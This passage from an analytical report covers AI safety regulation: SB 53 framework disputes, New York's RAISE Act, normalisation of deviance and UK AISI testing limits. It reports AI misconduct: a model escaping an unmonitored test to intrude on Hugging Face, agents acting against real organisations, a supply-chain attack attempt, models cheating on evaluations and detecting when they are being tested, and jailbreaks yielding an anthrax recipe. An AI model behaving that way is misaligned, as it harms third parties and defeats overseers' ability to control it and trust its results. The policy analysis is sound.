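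OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on indirect tests and expert judgement.

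The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint since.

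SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. If the case went to court, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI's own rule meant. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a clear rule is easier to break. The state could reduce the problem by requiring developers to resolve known ambiguities before releasing a model, and by interpreting any that remain against the company that wrote them.

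Gallagher describes similar disputes at other developers. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026, an updated mode of its Gemini 3 model scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the older model's evaluations still applied, then added that it had done further safety evaluations.

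In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. In both cases the company, not a regulator, decided whether its own rule applied.

### Incidents that the law may miss

On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Such laws could be more useful here than SB 53, because the intrusion may not qualify as a "critical safety incident" that a developer has to report.

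Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the intrusion caused nothing close to 50 deaths, and no one has reported $1 billion in damage. The intrusion could still count under a rule about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exception for such tests might not apply. But it is unclear whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deceiving the developer.

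California's definition of an incident would exclude many near misses involving AI models. This is a significant weakness because near misses, like the one at the Davis-Besse reactor, are among the best evidence about rare disasters. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by January 2027, but this review does not have to cover the definition of an incident.

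### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act became less strict before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law resembles SB 53, but it creates an office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of SB 53's 15 days.

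Losing the release ban matters more than the smaller penalties, because the ban was the only provision that limited risk regardless of what a developer had promised. Without it, New York will also rely mainly on frameworks that companies write.

Outside audits would move the law in the other direction. According to Bommasani and colleagues, New York and Illinois were both considering bills in 2025 that would require annual third-party audits. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law. An audit requirement would address developers judging their own compliance, but it would not fix weak frameworks. Gallagher points out that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its thinner framework because that framework is easy to follow. She suggests copying financial accounting, where an expert body supervised by a federal regulator writes the standards and companies cannot choose their own.

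Federal law could override, or pre-empt, all of these state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House's recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. By the start of December 2026, Congress had not pre-empted state AI laws and SB 53 was still in force.

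There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, since developers release the same model in every state. Bommasani and colleagues consider it critical to harmonise state rules to reduce the burden of compliance. But if federal law pre-empted state laws without replacing them, it would remove the duty to follow a framework as well as the differences between states. The White House accord would not replace that duty, because it is voluntary.

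SB 53 offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate rules. California can accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is about as strict as its own or stricter, even if that standard is a guidance document with no legal force. If a developer chose to follow the federal standard, failing to meet it would violate California law, so the state could make a voluntary federal standard binding.

### Normalisation of deviance

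Companies can also lower their standards without deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for how people gradually accept departures from their own safety rules because nothing has gone wrong. She developed the idea by studying the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe.

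Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the conditions for this process exist at AI companies. Competition pressures staff to release models quickly, and a run of releases without a disaster makes the next release seem safe. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases. Outsiders can do little to correct these problems because most of the expertise is inside the companies. The risk of an accident can grow even when people follow every procedure in good faith.

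The paper draws on three disasters: Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. Like Dagher's study of financial booms, it therefore cannot show how often organisations in similar conditions avoid disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that consistency with the theory is "not proof". Revised frameworks and departures of safety researchers could also be signs that companies are learning under difficult conditions.

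The paper proposes a test for whether companies are learning or deviance is becoming normal. Companies that are learning should revise their frameworks in response to new safety information, whereas if deviance is becoming normal, the revisions should follow competitive events and the wording should become more permissive. The paper does not run this test, but four of the revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI show what it might look like.

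| Revision | Direction | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: tests every six months instead of three | Looser | Avoiding rushed tests, after it missed a deadline by three days |
| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model | Looser | Competitors' behaviour |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no commitment to pause | Looser on pausing, with more reporting | Competitors' behaviour |
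| OpenAI, August 2026: more monitoring and a new framework | Stricter | The Hugging Face intrusion and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model |

The changes in 2025 and February 2026 fit normalisation better than learning, while the August 2026 change looks like learning. The 2024 change fits both, because six months may well allow better tests, but relaxing a deadline after missing it also turns a departure from the rule into the new rule.

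Four revisions are far too few to show whether companies loosen their frameworks in response to competitors' releases, and the stated reasons for the revisions come from the companies themselves. Even with many more revisions, timing alone would not settle the question, because many would follow a release by chance. If rivals release an important model once a month on average, a revision made at a random time has about a 63% chance (1 − e^−1) of coming within a month after a release. Researchers would have to show that revisions that loosen a framework follow competitors' releases more often than revisions that tighten one.

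Anthropic's February revision is also a poor example of what Vaughan described. The company changed its rule openly, gave reasons and faced immediate criticism, which is closer to deliberate deregulation. The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence of normalisation. The attorneys general quote a press report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and that OpenAI's staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many evaluations running at once. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. If staff had grown used to running tests without monitoring because earlier ones had ended safely, that would resemble what happened with the shuttle's seals. But the press report relies partly on unnamed sources and does not establish why the monitoring was off. The cause could also have been a rushed schedule or a simple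 mistake.

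## Whether government testers can keep pace with the models

Outside testers can notice when a developer's safety checks weaken, but only if they can still measure what the newest models can do. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more money for this than almost any other government body. It has grown a good deal since 2023, but the effort needed to test a frontier model has probably grown faster. The institute also has no legal right to examine a model before release.

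### Money, staff and mission

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2023. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's backing at £360 million. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, and at that rate £360 million would last about five and a half years. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Its American counterpart, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), gets about $10 million a year.

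The AI Security Institute's technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and now has more than 100. Staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join.

The number of models the AI Security Institute tests is harder to determine. Summaries on its blog name two tested models from 2024, three from 2025 and seven from January to October 2026. These are minimum figures, because some posts don't name the models and the institute keeps much of its research private. The increase could come from more testing, more publishing or both.

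The institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the responsible minister, wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that "Security" better described its focus on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute still studies whether models behave as intended and how people could keep control of them if they don't, so the change was smaller than the new name suggests.

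### Testing by permission

UK AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. This worked well in April 2026, when the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos. But even developers that cooperate don't tell the institute how they trained their leading models.

British testers' access to new models became uncertain in September. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In a letter that month, UK AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

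On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a return to testing after the Trump administration blocked access. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan was confident about the new arrangement, but said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

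No British law has changed this dependence. In March 2025 the government said it intended to legislate on the most powerful AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That October a peer asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

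The closest thing to a new power is a clause on AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not passed by the start of December 2026. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, but Miller, in *Cyber security*, reads it as a power to gather information after an incident, with near misses reported voluntarily if at all. Neither describes a routine right to test every frontier model before release.

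In November the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British safeguards. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), also notes that nothing obliges a company to act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants a new regulator with the power to delay or prohibit a release, while UK AISI continues to provide technical evidence. Separating the regulator from UK AISI could keep developers willing to talk to the testers. But the regulator would then need its own experts, or it would depend on UK AISI to tell it when to act.

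### Why the same effort buys less each year

Testers often measure a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, UK AISI first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. The estimates come from a narrow set of tasks, so they may not apply to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

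Old tests stop being informative as models improve, because once two models solve nearly every task, the results can't show which is more capable or by how much. Computer Weekly reports that models went from solving under 10% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks to about half of them in roughly two years. The institute also has harder tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. By early May 2026, two models had completed one of its multi-step attack simulations.

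METR has reached the limit of its test set. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. To measure a horizon of 40 hours, testers need enough tasks of around 40 hours and longer to see where the model starts to fail. Without such tasks, testers can give only a lower bound.

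Each attempt is also becoming more expensive. Most tests limit how much computing a model may use on a task, and UK AISI found that raising the limit changes both what the model can do and how fast frontier models appear to improve. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from how testers set the limit. But a test with a low limit may miss a real danger, and the institute warns in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

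Better safeguards also take longer to test. UK AISI's experts once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Several generations of models later, they needed several hours.

Government testers also have to keep the tests themselves safe. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). It has since made its test environment more secure and says more work remains.

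The institute also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so staff have to check how a model got its score before accepting it. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, which makes test results harder to interpret.

New models also arrive quickly. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, with GPT-5.5 between the first two, or about one model every ten weeks. Publicly downloadable models are catching up with closed ones faster too. UK AISI found that recent downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare after a warning about a closed model before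 anyone can download a similar one.

### How test hours grow

Suppose testers build a set of 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 10 hours. To check the length, they pay three people to complete each task. This takes 50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 hours, or about one person's working year. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and the testers want new tasks to keep up, the hours needed after t months are:

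hours = 1,500 × 2^(t/4)

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each task | 10 hours | 80 hours | 640 hours |
| Hours needed for 50 tasks | 1,500 | 12,000 | 96,000 |
| Working years | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Tasks affordable with 1,500 hours | 50 | 6 | Less than 1 |

A team with a fixed budget could use fewer tasks, but its results would be much less precise. If a model solves half of 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. If it solves half of six tasks, the margin is about 40 points, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

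The example assumes that testers replace the whole set each time, always use 50 tasks with three attempts at each, and find no faster method. They could ask experts to estimate how long a task would take instead of timing them, or test only the hardest parts of a long task. Both save time, but experts can guess wrong, and a model that completes each part may still fail to combine them. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. At UK AISI's original estimate of eight months, the hours would rise to about 4,200 after one year and 12,000 after two.

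### How long testers get before a release

Little is publicly known about how long testers have with a model. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but that does not show when testing began or how much testing the institute had to skip. The voluntary American framework allows up to 30 days but does not guarantee the full period.

A short testing period matters more as tasks get longer. Testers can repeat a one-hour test many times in a week, but may have time for only one attempt at a test that runs for several days. If something goes wrong, they may have to choose between an incomplete result and none at all. Drug reviewers under deadlines could at least refuse approval. UK AISI could help outsiders judge its findings by publishing the dates it received each model and finished testing, which would not help an attacker.

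### Automated testing and compliance

UK AISI already automates part of its testing. It released its testing software, Inspect, to the public in April 2024, and now has a tool called Transect that helps staff follow what an agent did during a long task. Another tool, optstop, ends a test once the result is precise enough and uses the saved computing for tests whose results are still uncertain. The institute's experts also use software to attack safeguards. The New York Times watched them send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax.

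These tools can save a great deal of time, but with a four-month doubling, software that doubled what each tester could do would offset only four months of growth, and a tenfold improvement would offset about 13 months. To keep up, the tools would have to keep improving as fast as the models. This is possible, because better models can also help to write and run tests. But if testers use one model to judge another, both may make the same mistakes, so people still need to check a sample.

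Automated compliance is mostly a forecast. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to evaluate models, monitor for incidents and write the reports regulators require. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI has made compliance cheap enough. This would reduce the risk of regulating too early and help smaller firms, which find compliance costs harder to bear.

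A rule that takes effect only once compliance is cheap would be inactive if a danger arrived sooner, so a legislature might want a second trigger based on what models can do. Cheaper reporting could also overwhelm a regulator that still reads every report by hand. O'Keefe and Frazier recognise this problem and say that automated compliance works best if regulators responsibly automate their own tasks too.

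### Evaluators inside companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise is legally binding, and it is unconfirmed whether any evaluator has started work under them. Existing outside testing is more limited. For example, UK AISI has tested how well frontier companies' internal monitoring systems detect misbehaving models.

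Permanent access would solve several of the institute's problems. An evaluator inside the company could start work during training instead of waiting for a finished model, and could see whether staff had switched off monitoring for a test. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee AI agents or intervene in the agents' actions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants for a similar reason.

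But embedded evaluators would not shorten long tests, and they would come from the same small pool of experts. Placing four at each of ten leading developers would take 40 people, equal to about two-fifths of UK AISI's technical staff. Embedded evaluators might also come to see a company's problems from its point of view. Rotating them between companies would reduce this risk, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful. They would be only advisers unless they had the right to report to a government without the company's approval.

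### Sharing the work between countries

National institutes already do some testing together. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. An international network of institutes also compares methods and ran a joint exercise on testing agents in 2025.

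Other plans are less advanced. Britain and Germany announced in June 2026 that they would work together on AI safety. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offers UK AISI's expertise to other countries and says the institute will publish details of new international standards. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

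Sharing is most useful for the labor-intensive work of building tests. If five institutes each need a test set that takes 12,000 hours to develop, building it together saves up to 48,000 hours. They should still run some tests of their own, because a flaw in a shared test would mislead all of them. Helping countries that have few testers may also add to UK AISI's workload, at least at first. Cooperation also depends on politics, as the reported American request to withhold models from Britain showed.

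### Growth without a statute

UK AISI's record is good evidence that a government can maintain its testing capacity without a law requiring it. The institute's technical team more than tripled in about two years, and the institute has survived two changes of prime minister. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested and reported them to the companies so that they could be fixed. The latest Budget provides another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, although the government has not said how much the institute will get. A law would not guarantee these resources. The AI Office is backed by a law, but its safety team is less than half the size of the institute's technical staff.

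The institute's inability to punish developers may even help it, because developers have less reason to hide problems from it. But its critics doubt that persuasion will be enough. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objects that the government's October plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

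Staff growth also has to be compared with growth in the work. If the effort needed to test each model had risen in line with task length, it would have grown eightfold over two years, even at the slower rate of doubling every eight months. A team about 3.3 times as large would then cover a share of the work only about 40% as large as before. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some tests, such as chemistry questions, take no longer than they used to, and the institute has better tools and more computing power. A reliable estimate would require figures for the staff time spent on each model.

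The institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), also warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, although they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

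More money can pay for longer tests and better tools, but it would not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. A British law might not have secured access either, because the developer was American and the US government had reportedly asked it to keep new models from British testers.
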